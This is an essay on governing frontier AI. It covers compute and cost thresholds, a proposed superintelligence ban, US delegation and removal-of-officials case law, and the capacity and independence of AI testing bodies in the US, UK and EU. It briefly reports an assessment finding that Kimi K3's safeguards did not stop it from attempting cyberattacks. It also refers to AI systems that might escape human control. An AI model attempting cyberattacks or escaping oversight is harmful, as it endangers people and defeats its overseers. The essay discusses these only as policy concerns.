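After objections that the bill would stifle innovation, the state Assembly replaced the capability test with a cost test. A newly trained model had to exceed the compute threshold and cost more than $100 million to train. From 2027 a state agency could reset the compute figure by regulation, but only the Legislature could change the $100 million figure because it was in the statute.

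The cost test would have made no difference at first, because training at that scale already cost more than $100 million, but it would have mattered a good deal later. Suppose that 10^26 operations initially cost $120 million and that the price of computing halved every two years. After four years the same training run would cost $30 million, and a developer would need about 3.3 × 10^26 operations to spend $100 million. The effective threshold would have more than tripled without anyone deciding to raise it. The agency could not have fixed this by lowering the compute figure, because a model that cost less than $100 million would still have been exempt. In his veto message, Governor Gavin Newsom objected that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public false reassurance, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

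Biden's executive order set a temporary threshold. It described the models of concern in general terms, such as those that could make it substantially easier for non-experts to produce biological weapons, and told the Commerce Department to write precise technical conditions and keep them up to date. Until the department did so, the order used the 10^26 figure, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A temporary threshold lets a law apply immediately. The final SB 1047 had one too, since its original figure would have stayed in force until the agency adopted another. But the temporary number risks becoming permanent, as 10^26 more or less has.

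Under the EU's AI Act, the legal test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", and passing the compute threshold only creates a presumption that it does. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on other evidence such as benchmark results and the number of users. This is more flexible than a fixed number, but developers of models below the threshold can't be certain they are exempt.

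### A threshold that can only go up

The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise its compute threshold but not lower it. The bill also requires the threshold to be set at the level that best captures models presenting catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. These provisions can conflict, because better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold.

Suppose that in 2027 it takes 4 × 10^26 operations to train a model that can give expert help with a biological weapon, and that better algorithms halve the requirement every year. After t years the computation needed is

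C(t) = 4 × 10^26 × 2^(−t)

This comes to 2 × 10^26 after one year, 10^26 after two and 5 × 10^25 after three. The bill covers only models above 10^26, so by the second anniversary a developer could train an equally dangerous model outside the law. The Under Secretary might well notice this in the two-year review, but the office could only leave the threshold where it was and ask Congress for help.

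A developer that trained only such models would not have to publish reports on them or report incidents. A large company would still have duties for its bigger models, but its safety framework would not need to cover the smaller ones. The Commerce Secretary's proposed power to suspend dangerous models would also apply only to frontier models. The bill closes part of the gap by adding the computation used in later modifications, such as fine-tuning, to that of the original training. It does not count the computation behind a larger model whose answers a developer uses to train a smaller one.

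The limit is there to protect small firms. Without it, an official could later extend federal duties to start-ups that Congress never meant to cover. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office argues in a statement that tying coverage to heavy investment lets smaller innovators build technology instead of dealing with red tape. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Representative Scott Franklin, another sponsor, describes the target as a handful of companies. The limit also has a democratic rationale, which is that a vote should be required to impose duties on new people but not to relieve people of them. As computing gets cheaper and more firms cross 10^26, an official may also need to raise the threshold to keep small firms out.

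But raising the threshold removes protection from the public, who also get no vote on the change. The dollar thresholds already shield small firms from the most expensive duties. If the Under Secretary could lower the compute figure to 5 × 10^25 without changing the dollar figures, a newly covered start-up would have to publish reports on its models and report incidents, but it would not need a safety framework, an auditor or a verifier. The burden would be real, since violations could cost up to $1 million a day, but it is modest compared with the risk in the example.

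King, who supports the bill, would let the compute threshold move in either direction. He would also cover any model that scored high enough on rigorous benchmarks chosen by the Commerce Department. That would revive the idea behind SB 1047's capability test and let an agency replace the benchmarks as they became outdated. Congress could still protect small firms by forbidding the agency to lower the dollar thresholds.

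### Whether to build the systems at all

All these laws assume that companies will keep building more capable models. Some legislators think the largest question is whether to allow this, and that a legislature should decide it openly. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026).

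The democratic case for a vote is strong because building a system that might escape human control would put everyone at risk, and no election could undo an escape. Experts in testing can show how likely an escape is, but their expertise doesn't give them the right to accept the risk for everyone else. Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers would consider whether to accept that risk only one developer at a time, as they weighed benefits against risks.

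Companies now largely decide the pace of AI development. Lau and colleagues recount that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive called on the industry to slow down, and OpenAI's chief executive agreed. Four subscribers to AI services then sued, alleging that the companies had broken antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. OpenAI nonetheless paused training of its most capable models later that month. A pause required by Congress would not be open to that kind of antitrust claim, and it would also bind companies that had not promised to pause.

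A ban still requires someone to define which systems count as superintelligent, and a list of precursor traits in a statute could age as badly as a compute threshold. Reason's article argues that the bill would cover AI that already exists. Developers might get around a narrow list, but if Congress let the new department revise the list, the department would decide much of what the ban meant. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. Even that ban would have to distinguish forbidden research from ordinary programming, at a time when AI already writes most of the leading companies' code.

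## How much may a legislature hand to an agency?

If Congress banned superintelligent AI and let a new department define the term, developers would probably sue, and a court would have to decide whether Congress had delegated too much power. American courts almost never strike down such a grant, but they quite often read one so narrowly that the agency gets little power from it. How Congress words the grant therefore matters a great deal.

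### The "intelligible principle" test

Article I of the US Constitution vests "all legislative Powers herein granted" in Congress. Courts infer from this that Congress may not give its lawmaking power to anyone else, a rule called the nondelegation doctrine. Congress may still leave decisions to the officials who carry out its laws, and has done so since 1789, when it provided pensions for wounded soldiers under whatever regulations the President might make.

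Since 1928, judges have decided whether a grant of power to an agency is lawful by looking for an "intelligible principle" in the statute. In *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court explained that Congress must make clear the general policy the agency has to pursue and the limits of its power, and that courts and the public must be able to tell whether the agency has followed the law. Congress must give more guidance when it grants power over the whole economy than when it asks an agency to define a country grain elevator.

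Most wording passes:

| Words in the statute | Power granted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No criterion at all | Ban shipments of certain petroleum products | Struck down, 1935 |
| "Codes of fair competition" | Approve codes governing industries nationwide | Struck down, 1935 |
| "Public interest" | License broadcasters | Upheld, 1943 |
| "Just and reasonable" | Set natural gas rates | Upheld, 1944 |
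| "Requisite to protect the public health" | Set air quality standards | Upheld, 2001 |
| "Sufficient" | Charge phone companies to fund subsidies | Upheld, 2025 |

The Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only in the two 1935 cases. In *Panama Refining*, Congress had not told the President whether, when or why to ban the shipments. In *Schechter Poultry*, it had given little guidance beyond the general aim of reviving the economy. The Harvard Law Review's comment on the latest case, *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025), calls the doctrine "remarkably lax".

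Judges read phrases like "public interest" in context, though the words alone may look as empty as the 1935 wording. The broadcasting statute was about allocating a limited number of radio frequencies, and the Court drew the meaning of "public interest" from that task.

### The challenge in *Gundy* and the 2025 answer

*Gundy v. United States* (2019) concerned a law that let the Attorney General decide how registration rules applied to sex offenders convicted before the law passed. The Court upheld it, but Justice Neil Gorsuch argued in dissent that the intelligible-principle test was too weak and had no basis in the Constitution. He would allow Congress to set a policy and let others fill in the details, or to make a rule depend on facts that the executive finds. Congress could also assign the executive work that already falls within executive power, such as parts of foreign affairs. Only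 four justices supported the existing test, according to The Regulatory Review's *Constitutional Continuity in a Time of Change*, and many lawyers expected the Court to abandon it.

A 1996 US statute requires phone companies to pay into a fund that subsidises service for rural areas, poor households, schools and others. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the percentage they pay each quarter. Congress set no rate or cap, and required only that the amount be "sufficient" for the purpose. Consumers' Research, a non-profit group, argued that this handed the FCC the power to tax. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the arrangement by six votes to three.

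Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion reads "sufficient" as setting both a minimum and a maximum. She points out that if you asked a friend to order enough food for five and 500 boxes of pizza arrived, you wouldn't think he had followed instructions. The maximum is meaningful because Congress also specified who should benefit and which services qualify, requiring that the services be essential, affordable and already in wide use.

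The statute describes the subsidised services as an "evolving level" that the FCC sets periodically as technology advances. The challengers said this let the agency redefine its own job. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the FCC could update the services only within fixed criteria. If Congress had defined the programme as a landline in every home, it would have become obsolete. By the same reasoning, Congress can let an agency update AI rules as models change, as long as the statute fixes their purpose and limits.

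Gorsuch, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, argued that the statute failed even the lenient test. He found no case in which the Court had let an agency levy a domestic tax without Congress setting the rate, except perhaps some old property taxes with a fixed total. The phone companies' rate had risen from under 4% in 1998 to nearly 37% in 2025 with no change in the statute, though he conceded that this was partly because phone revenue had shrunk. He also accused the majority of rewriting the law to save it by requiring the FCC to satisfy every criterion, when the agency had long said it only had to consider each one.

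The challengers would have accepted a numerical cap. Kagan replied that Congress could then authorise a tax of up to $5 trillion, which would limit nothing. Gorsuch thought even an absurd cap would help, because every member of Congress would have to defend it to constituents. That is a good argument about accountability, but a cap gives the agency no guidance on how to use its power. The two justices also disagreed about how much spending had grown. Gorsuch started from 1998 and found that it had nearly doubled after adjusting for inflation. Kagan started from 1999, when the new programmes were running, and found a rise from $7.4 billion to $8.4 billion.

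They did agree that a more important power needs firmer guidance. An essay on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, Notice & Comment, suggests that lower courts may develop this point. The principle could matter for a law covering a technology that most of the economy uses.

### Major questions and the end of deference

A valid grant of power may still not cover what an agency does with it. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had read its authority to determine the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants as permission to shift electricity generation away from coal across the country. The Supreme Court rejected this reading under the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear authorisation from Congress to decide matters of vast economic or political significance. Dictionary definitions allowed the EPA's reading, but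 the Court doubted that Congress would have made so large a decision in such vague words.

When an agency loses under this doctrine, the statute stays in force, and Congress can reverse the result by expressly granting the power. If the agency lost on nondelegation grounds, Congress would have to make more of the policy itself.

For forty years, under a decision called *Chevron*, courts accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute if the reading was reasonable. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended that practice, and judges now decide the best reading for themselves. But a statute can still expressly leave a judgement to an agency, in which case the court checks that the agency stayed within the limits of its discretion and reasoned properly. In *Article I, Section 1*, a paired debate with Rao, the Yale law professor William Eskridge stresses that this form of deference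 survived. Drafters therefore have a reason to write "as the Secretary determines" where they want the Secretary's judgement to count.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh, concurring in the FCC case, thought these two developments had eased many of the worries about broad delegation. Gorsuch replied that neither helps when Congress clearly and deliberately surrenders its power, because a court then has no ambiguity to resolve.

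### What the tariff ruling added

The Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) concerned a 1977 law that lets the President "regulate" imports during a national emergency. President Trump had used it to put tariffs on goods from nearly every trading partner. Six justices held that the power to regulate did not include the power to tax, and noted that the government could not name any statute in which it did. An AI agency with authority only to "regulate" developers would therefore have trouble taxing them to pay for its inspectors.

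The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) describes how the six justices split over the major questions doctrine. Only Chief Justice John Roberts, Gorsuch and Justice Amy Coney Barrett relied on it. Kagan and two others reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation.

Six justices would still apply the doctrine to a domestic AI regulator if their views hold. Kavanaugh's dissent, which Thomas and Alito joined, argued for an exception in foreign affairs but would have left the rule for domestic agencies unchanged.

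Roberts and the justices who joined him also refused to exempt emergency statutes from the requirement for clear authorisation. They rejected a foreign affairs exception for tariffs, because the Constitution gives Congress alone the peacetime power to impose them, but accepted that Congress may mean to give the President wide latitude in other matters of foreign affairs or national security. A government defending strict AI rules would surely argue that they protect against biological weapons and foreign attack. It is unclear whether that argument would loosen the requirement, especially if the rules bound American companies selling to American customers.

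### "Regulate AI in the public interest"

If Congress gave the Commerce Department this power in a statute that contained little else, and a developer challenged the first rule, a judge applying the nondelegation doctrine would look for a policy and for boundaries. The phrase "public interest" provides them only when the rest of the statute gives it meaning, and the rest of this statute would give it none. The subject is also very broad, because "AI" covers spam filters and hospital software as well as frontier models. The clause therefore resembles the 1935 industrial codes more than the broadcasting law.

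A court might still avoid striking the clause down by confining it to minor matters, since judges try to read statutes in ways that keep them constitutional. If the department then required a licence before the release of any frontier model, it would lose under the major questions doctrine because Congress had never mentioned licensing. After *Loper Bright*, judges rather than the department would also decide what "AI" covered.

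The clause would probably fail, or survive in a form too weak to be useful. Congress would need to specify which models and harms the clause covers and which powers it grants, such as requiring tests or blocking a release. Adding more broad goals wouldn't help much.

### "Set a compute threshold that captures models posing catastrophic risk"

This clause has the agency choose one number for a stated purpose. It would probably pass the intelligible-principle test if the statute defined catastrophic risk, as the FRONTIER Act does. But the word "captures" limits only how high the agency can set the threshold. If dangerous models begin at 10^26 operations, a threshold of 10^22 would capture all of them, along with a great many harmless models.

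The FRONTIER Act closes that gap. The U.S. House text requires thresholds that encompass the models and developers that present catastrophic risk "and do not encompass" those that don't. This exclusion works like the ceiling in "sufficient". No computation threshold will separate the two groups perfectly, but the bill requires only the level "best calculated" to do so, which an agency can provide.

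The clause might even satisfy Gorsuch's *Gundy* dissent, since the agency would mostly be finding a fact, how much computation is associated with danger. That finding would also require a judgment about how likely a disaster must be before a model counts as a risk.

The major questions doctrine should cause little trouble, because Congress would have expressly allowed the agency to set the number. If Congress wanted the agency to lower a threshold as well as raise one, it should say "raise or lower", since a large cut could subject hundreds of companies to the rules and invite the argument that Congress never approved it. Under *Loper Bright*, the bill's words "the Under Secretary determines" leave the choice of number to the official. Judges would interpret "catastrophic risk" themselves and then ask whether the official had chosen the number reasonably.

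### Benefits that "outweigh" catastrophic risk

The FRONTIER Act treats a very large developer's risk mitigation as acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Private verifiers would apply this standard, which raises a separate constitutional problem. If an agency applied it instead, the standard would probably survive the intelligible-principle test, because it states a policy, covers only certain developers and defines one side of the comparison in detail. The Court has upheld looser standards, and it accepts that officials applying a statute may have to weigh competing considerations.

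The bill is much vaguer about benefits, leaving unclear whether they include a company's profits or a military advantage. In the FCC case, Gorsuch quoted an old complaint that some balancing tests are like asking whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. Judges who share his view could object that legislators should be the ones to weigh medical discoveries against a chance of mass death. The clause's main defense is the bill's detailed definition of catastrophic risk, but that definition doesn't resolve this objection.

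The major questions doctrine would matter if the Under Secretary used the standard to ban a model. The bill makes the standard the benchmark for assessment but does not expressly bar the release of a model that fails it. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the Under Secretary's rulemaking power as "narrow". The Secretary of Commerce, by contrast, would have an express power to suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An Under Secretary who treated the benefits test as a general licensing power would be making much the same argument that failed for the EPA.

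*Loper Bright* adds to the uncertainty. The definition of acceptable mitigation doesn't include "as the Under Secretary determines", so a court could decide for itself whether profits count. Congress could settle that by listing the benefits that count. The Under Secretary would have more latitude in judging whether a verifier's plan was adequate, because the bill calls for a formal finding on that.

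Courts would probably uphold both clauses, even though the one about a technical number has more precise limits than the one about how many lives to risk. Courts enforce a minimum, and a delegation that meets it can still leave the public with little say over the risk it bears.

### Would stricter limits protect voters?

In her contribution to Eskridge and Rao, federal judge Neomi Rao calls for stronger enforcement of nondelegation. She argues that laws made by elected representatives rest on the consent of the people, and that a large legislature is harder for a small faction to control. She adds that delegation lets legislators avoid blame for hard choices and then pressure the agency privately.

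She adds that Congress has difficulty taking a power back. If every member votes, passing a bill that the President will sign takes 218 representatives and 51 senators, while repealing it over a veto takes 290 and 67. Roberts made a similar point about the tariffs, which Congress could have stopped only with a veto-proof majority.

Eskridge would let Congress delegate freely but hold agencies firmly to the limits and procedures it sets. He warns that strict nondelegation would impose "huge governance costs" and might unsettle decades of existing rules. He also doubts that judges apply the major questions doctrine evenly. In 2022 the Court blocked an emergency rule on Covid vaccination for large employers. The statute covered grave danger from toxic "agents", which Eskridge thinks plainly included the virus. He suspected the Court's Republican majority of using the doctrine more against President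 Biden than against President Trump. The tariff ruling weakens that suspicion, since two of Trump's own appointees applied the doctrine to one of his main policies, but three other Republican appointees voted to uphold the tariffs.

Strict limits on delegation could also strengthen the President, whom they are meant to restrain. Under Kavanaugh's concurrence in the FCC case, courts would largely leave national security delegations alone and be stricter about delegations to agencies whose heads the President can't remove. If courts struck down a detailed AI statute but left broad security powers intact, a President who wanted to control AI would have good reason to use those powers, probably with less public process.

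The effect of a court striking down a delegation depends largely on how Congress responds. Congress has sometimes repaired the law. When the Supreme Court struck down a 1935 coal statute for giving power to private producers, Congress passed a revised version that put a federal commission in charge, and the Court upheld it. But Congress has not yet passed a frontier AI safety law. If a court struck down the first one, AI companies might keep writing the rules for several more years.

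### Germany, the European Union and Britain

Germany's constitution has a stricter rule. Article 80 of the Basic Law allows a statute to authorise regulations only if the statute specifies the content, purpose and extent of the power. Its drafters remembered 1933, when parliament let Hitler's cabinet make laws. The Federal Constitutional Court has added that parliament must itself decide matters essential to fundamental rights. In 2016 the court enforced these limits by striking down part of a beef-labelling law that let a ministry decide which breaches were crimes.

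Constitutional limits on delegation can still leave room to regulate dangerous technology. In its 1978 *Kalkar* decision, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered a new type of nuclear reactor. The Atomic Energy Act required precautions in line with "the state of science and technology" and left regulators to interpret that standard. The court accepted the open wording because parliament had itself decided to permit nuclear power, and because fixed technical rules would have protected people less well as knowledge advanced. The court did not demand zero risk, but the regulator had to refuse the licence if science called for a precaution that engineers couldn't yet build.

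A German court would very likely reject the "public interest" clause and could well accept the compute threshold. The benefits test would be harder to defend than the threshold. In *Kalkar*, parliament had chosen a demanding level of protection, and a reactor's usefulness did not excuse missing precautions, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let large benefits excuse them.

Germany's experience suggests that firm limits on delegation can coexist with flexible safety rules. It applies only partly to the United States, because a German government normally has a majority in parliament and can fix a defective statute fairly quickly, while an American President often can't.

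The European Union sets a similar limit. Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows a law to let the European Commission supplement or amend only the law's "non-essential elements". In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice annulled rules on sea-border patrols because they gave border guards powers that affected fundamental rights, and granting those powers involved political choices that belonged to the legislature. The Commission's power to amend the AI Act's compute threshold looks legally safer, because the underlying test of "high-impact capabilities" stays in the Act.

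EU law is stricter about delegating power to separate agencies. Under the *Meroni* doctrine, which comes from a 1958 case, an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers but not broad policy discretion. The Court of Justice relaxed this somewhat in 2014, when it let the EU's financial markets agency restrict short selling in emergencies because the law set precise conditions and courts could review the decisions. The doctrine poses little difficulty for the EU's AI Office, which is part of the Commission. An independent European AI agency could run tests and might order a withdrawal under strict conditions, but its authority to decide how much catastrophic risk Europeans should accept would be doubtful.

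British courts impose no comparable limit, because they can't strike down an Act of Parliament. Parliament can even let ministers amend statutes by regulation, through what are known as Henry VIII clauses. Judges check whether a minister has stayed within the power granted, and they read a Henry VIII clause narrowly if its scope is in doubt. In 2016 the UK Supreme Court ruled a residence test for legal aid unlawful because the minister had no power to introduce it by regulation.

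British and American courts treated broad delegations differently during the pandemic. In December 2020 the Court of Appeal in London upheld a national lockdown that ministers had imposed under a general public health Act. About thirteen months later, the US Supreme Court blocked the vaccination rule. If Parliament told a minister to "regulate AI in the public interest", a British court would enforce the clause as written, so objectors would have to persuade members of Parliament to vote against it.

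## Can an expert agency be competent, independent and accountable?

An agency can be given power lawfully and still use it badly. A regulator of frontier AI needs staff who can tell a good safety test from a bad one. They need enough independence to report results that embarrass a company or a President, and the public needs a way to correct them when they get something wrong. Independence and accountability are hard to combine because anyone with the power to correct an agency can also use that power to pressure it.

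### How commissions lost their protection

For most of the past century, Congress put many expert agencies under commissions whose members the President could not fire at will. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, has five commissioners with seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. Its statute let the President remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court upheld that limit in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935).

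In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He did not accuse them of inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and said only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld Slaughter's removal by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the President, who must therefore be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it. He counted the FTC's rulemaking, in-house decisions and lawsuits against companies as exercises of executive power.

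The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that Congress probably can't give for-cause removal protection to the members of any commission that wields executive power. An AI regulator that could bind developers would wield some of that power. In her *Slaughter* dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor listed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Chemical Safety Board among the agencies whose members could now lose that protection, and an AI safety commission would have resembled both.

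Congress could still write fixed terms and party balance into a statute, but they would no longer protect the regulator from the President. Sotomayor pointed out that a President can get around a bipartisan requirement by firing every commissioner from the other party, and could even leave a commission with only its chair.

### Whether presidential control is democratic control

Roberts defended the result as more democratic. He argued that voters choose the President and the President can remove officials, so voters know whom to blame when an agency fails. If the President can't remove an official, voters can't hold that official accountable through the President. Roberts also doubted that independence produces neutral expertise, arguing that an agency shielded from the President often becomes more subservient to Congress. He drew support from a 2001 article by Kagan, who joined the dissent.

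Justice Neil Gorsuch, concurring, told the story of William Humphrey, the commissioner in the 1935 case. Humphrey was a former congressman who had lost a Senate race, and his main qualification seems to have been loyalty to the Republican Party. He also had close ties to lumber interests that the FTC had investigated. President Franklin Roosevelt wanted someone friendlier to the New Deal, so he fired Humphrey. Gorsuch added that policymaking nearly always involves trade-offs between competing values, even when technical experts do it.

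Sotomayor answered that accountability to the President is only one of the things a government needs. Nineteenth-century critics had warned that officials who could lose their jobs at any moment would flatter the President instead of serving the public. Presidents already had other means of control, since they often chose an agency's chair, shaped its budget and could dismiss a commissioner who neglected the job. The FTC's priorities had shifted from one administration to the next. Congresses had created these commissions with the agreement of more than a dozen Presidents, so elected officials had themselves chosen to keep some distance between the President and the regulators.

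Roberts's argument is strong for decisions about how much risk to accept, because a President who makes them badly can lose votes. It is weaker for measuring risk, because voters can punish a President for ignoring a dangerous test result only if they hear about it, and a President who controls the testers can keep the result quiet. Voters also weigh the economy, foreign wars and everything else, and a President in a second term can't run again.

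### The Federal Reserve exception

On the same day, the Court voted five to four to keep the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, partly independent of the President. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that Trump had tried to remove a governor, Lisa Cook, over mortgage fraud she allegedly committed before taking office. The majority held that the President needed cause to remove her and had to give her notice and a chance to respond. It did not decide whether he could eventually remove her.

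The Court relied mainly on history. Early Congresses had kept the First and Second Banks of the United States free of full presidential control, and the majority saw the Federal Reserve as their successor. The Congressional Research Service suggests that other officials who want protection may need a similar precedent from the founding era. An AI regulator would struggle to find one, though it could easily argue that AI safety should be treated like monetary policy, because in both fields a politician may gain from a decision whose harms come later. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority in *Slaughter* but dissented in *Cook*, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings.

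### What could still insulate an AI regulator

Congress keeps control over how agencies work even where it can no longer decide which officials can be fired. The Congressional Research Service lists several tools for this, including Senate confirmation, procedural requirements and quorums (the minimum number of members who must be present for a commission to act).

If a five-member AI commission had a quorum of four and a President fired the two members from the other party, the remaining three could do nothing until the Senate confirmed a replacement. That would discourage a President who wanted to use the commission against a disfavoured company, but it would help one who wanted no AI regulation at all. Requiring four votes for a decision has the same weakness. Both rules guard better against abuse than against neglect, which may be the greater danger for a safety regulator.

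Secure funding helps only if the agency's head wants to spend it. In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding, which comes from the Federal Reserve instead of an annual vote in Congress. The following year the bureau's acting head requested no money for the next quarter. Congress could therefore pair money with specific duties, such as testing every newly released frontier model.

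A duty to publish is probably the most useful protection. If a statute required the regulator to release its test results within 30 days, with narrow exceptions for dangerous details, an official who withheld them would be breaking the law. An expert panel could also publish its own advice, which the regulator would have to answer. The government might still replace the panel's members, but it would have to do so publicly.

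Roberts also left room for offices without executive power, noting that earlier cases treated investigating and informing as work that can assist Congress. Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own functions. It could perhaps set up an AI testing office modeled on GAO, its auditor, and shield its head from the President. Such an office could publish its findings about a model but could not fine the developer or order the model's withdrawal. It would need the developer's cooperation or a congressional subpoena to get access.

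It is less certain whether the President can remove ordinary staff. The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that *Slaughter* did not directly address civil servants or lower-ranking officers but could support arguments that the President may remove them too. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that some of the majority's language was "exceptionally broad". If courts read that language broadly, a President could replace the people who run the tests as well as the officials who sign the results.

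### America's testing centre

The closest thing the United States has to an expert AI regulator is a small centre in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

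CAISI evaluates models but has no legal power to demand access to them, so it depends on agreements with developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release. A company that dislikes the centre's findings could decline to renew its agreement. When the administration restricted Anthropic's strongest models in June 2026, it used export controls, which CAISI does not administer.

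CAISI's budget is small. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts it at $11.0 million, with a request for $28.0 million in the 2027 financial year. If each employee cost $250,000 in pay and overheads, $11 million would support 44 people and leave nothing for computing. The increase would come while NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole shrank by about 14%, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. Representative Jay Obernolte, now a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, has said the centre probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. A developer in that bill's top tier would have spent an average of at least $3.3 billion a year on AI, about 300 times CAISI's budget.

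Even with more money, the centre's purpose would remain unsettled. Gates and Szakal describe the funding increase as a way to test for cyber, chemical and biological threats, but also to speed up innovation and secure American dominance of the market. An agency that promotes an industry may hesitate to publish results that hurt that industry. Congress faced the same conflict in nuclear power and in 1974 split the Atomic Energy Commission, moving its safety work to a separate regulator.

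CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, wrote to the Commerce Secretary that many people blamed the administration's hostility to Anthropic, but his letter offered no direct proof of that motive (Khanna, 2026). Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary (*Scoop*, 2026), while Khanna cited reports that the White House had forced him out. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. The Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but had not done so by early November.

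By then the White House had become more involved in the centre's work. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move there and answer to the President's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) cites two anonymous former officials who said the centre's staff had been asked to report there informally. Critics feared that politics would bias the findings. Others thought that being closer to the President might bring the centre more influence and money, which is plausible for an office this small.

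Presidential control has most clearly affected what CAISI publishes, though the record is inconsistent. In June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the two White House officials, rather than to the Commerce Secretary who formally oversees CAISI, about reports that someone had told it to stop publishing its evaluations of frontier models (Budd 2026). Yet in July CAISI and its British counterpart published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Part of Khanna's complaint in August was that CAISI no longer published its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. By November ABC News was reporting that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. Under the administration's AI plan, CAISI was to publish evaluations of Chinese models only "as appropriate", so a decision to stop broke no obvious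 rule.

### Britain and the European Union

According to ABC News, Britain's AI Security Institute has about eight times CAISI's budget, which implies roughly $80 million a year. The government founded it in 2023 inside its science ministry, as a research body without a regulator's powers, and it too has relied on developers for access. Its advantage is mainly competence, because it can pay for more specialists and computing. Developers gain something from tests that their own staff could not easily repeat.

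The independence of the UK's AI Security Institute depends on custom and civil service rules, because it is part of a ministry and ministers answer for it in Parliament. But Parliament could make it a statutory regulator with a board that ministers could dismiss only for cause. British courts could not strike down that protection, whereas the US Supreme Court struck down a similar one for FTC commissioners.

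The EU's AI Office has more legal power than either. The AI Act lets the European Commission, acting through the office, demand documents from developers, evaluate their models and appoint outside experts to help. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. When the Commission set up the office in 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff, though many of them would work on subjects other than frontier safety.

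The office is formally no more independent than CAISI. It is part of the Commission, whose political leaders also want a larger European AI industry. The Act partly makes up for this with a scientific panel of independent experts, who can send the office a formal alert about a model they consider dangerous. The office must then decide how to respond. An American panel with the same right would not need power to make rules or bring cases, so *Slaughter* should pose less of a problem for it than for a commission.

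### The FRONTIER Act's one-line office

The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have far more power than CAISI. This official would set and update rules, license private verifiers, and receive incident reports. Developers could black out sensitive passages in what they publish, but the Under Secretary would see the full text.

The bill creates the post in a single line of its definitions, which says that the Secretary of Commerce appoints the Under Secretary. It requires no Senate vote. By contrast, the Senate confirmed Raman as Under Secretary for Standards and Technology in May 2026, according to NIST (2026). Confirmation would let senators question a nominee in public about industry ties and technical knowledge. It could also leave the post empty for months, which is a problem when the first regulations are due in 180 days.

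This arrangement also carries a legal risk, because the Constitution lets a department head appoint only "inferior" officers, who work under the supervision of someone the Senate has confirmed. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021) the Supreme Court held that patent judges appointed this way could not issue final decisions that no superior could review. A verifier that lost its licence might raise the same objection. Congress could avoid the problem by requiring the Senate to confirm the Under Secretary or by stating that the Secretary may overrule the Under Secretary.

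The June draft gave most of these duties to CAISI's director. It authorised $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029 and let the centre pay technical experts above the normal federal scale. The July bill dropped all of this, does not mention CAISI and allows only limited fees. Congress could still fund the new office in an annual spending bill, and later amendments may fill the gap. But the bill as written would require the Under Secretary to find staff, build a secure reporting system and write several sets of regulations in six months, which is about the shortest time in which an established agency can expect to finish one set.

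### Checking a regulator that knows less than the companies

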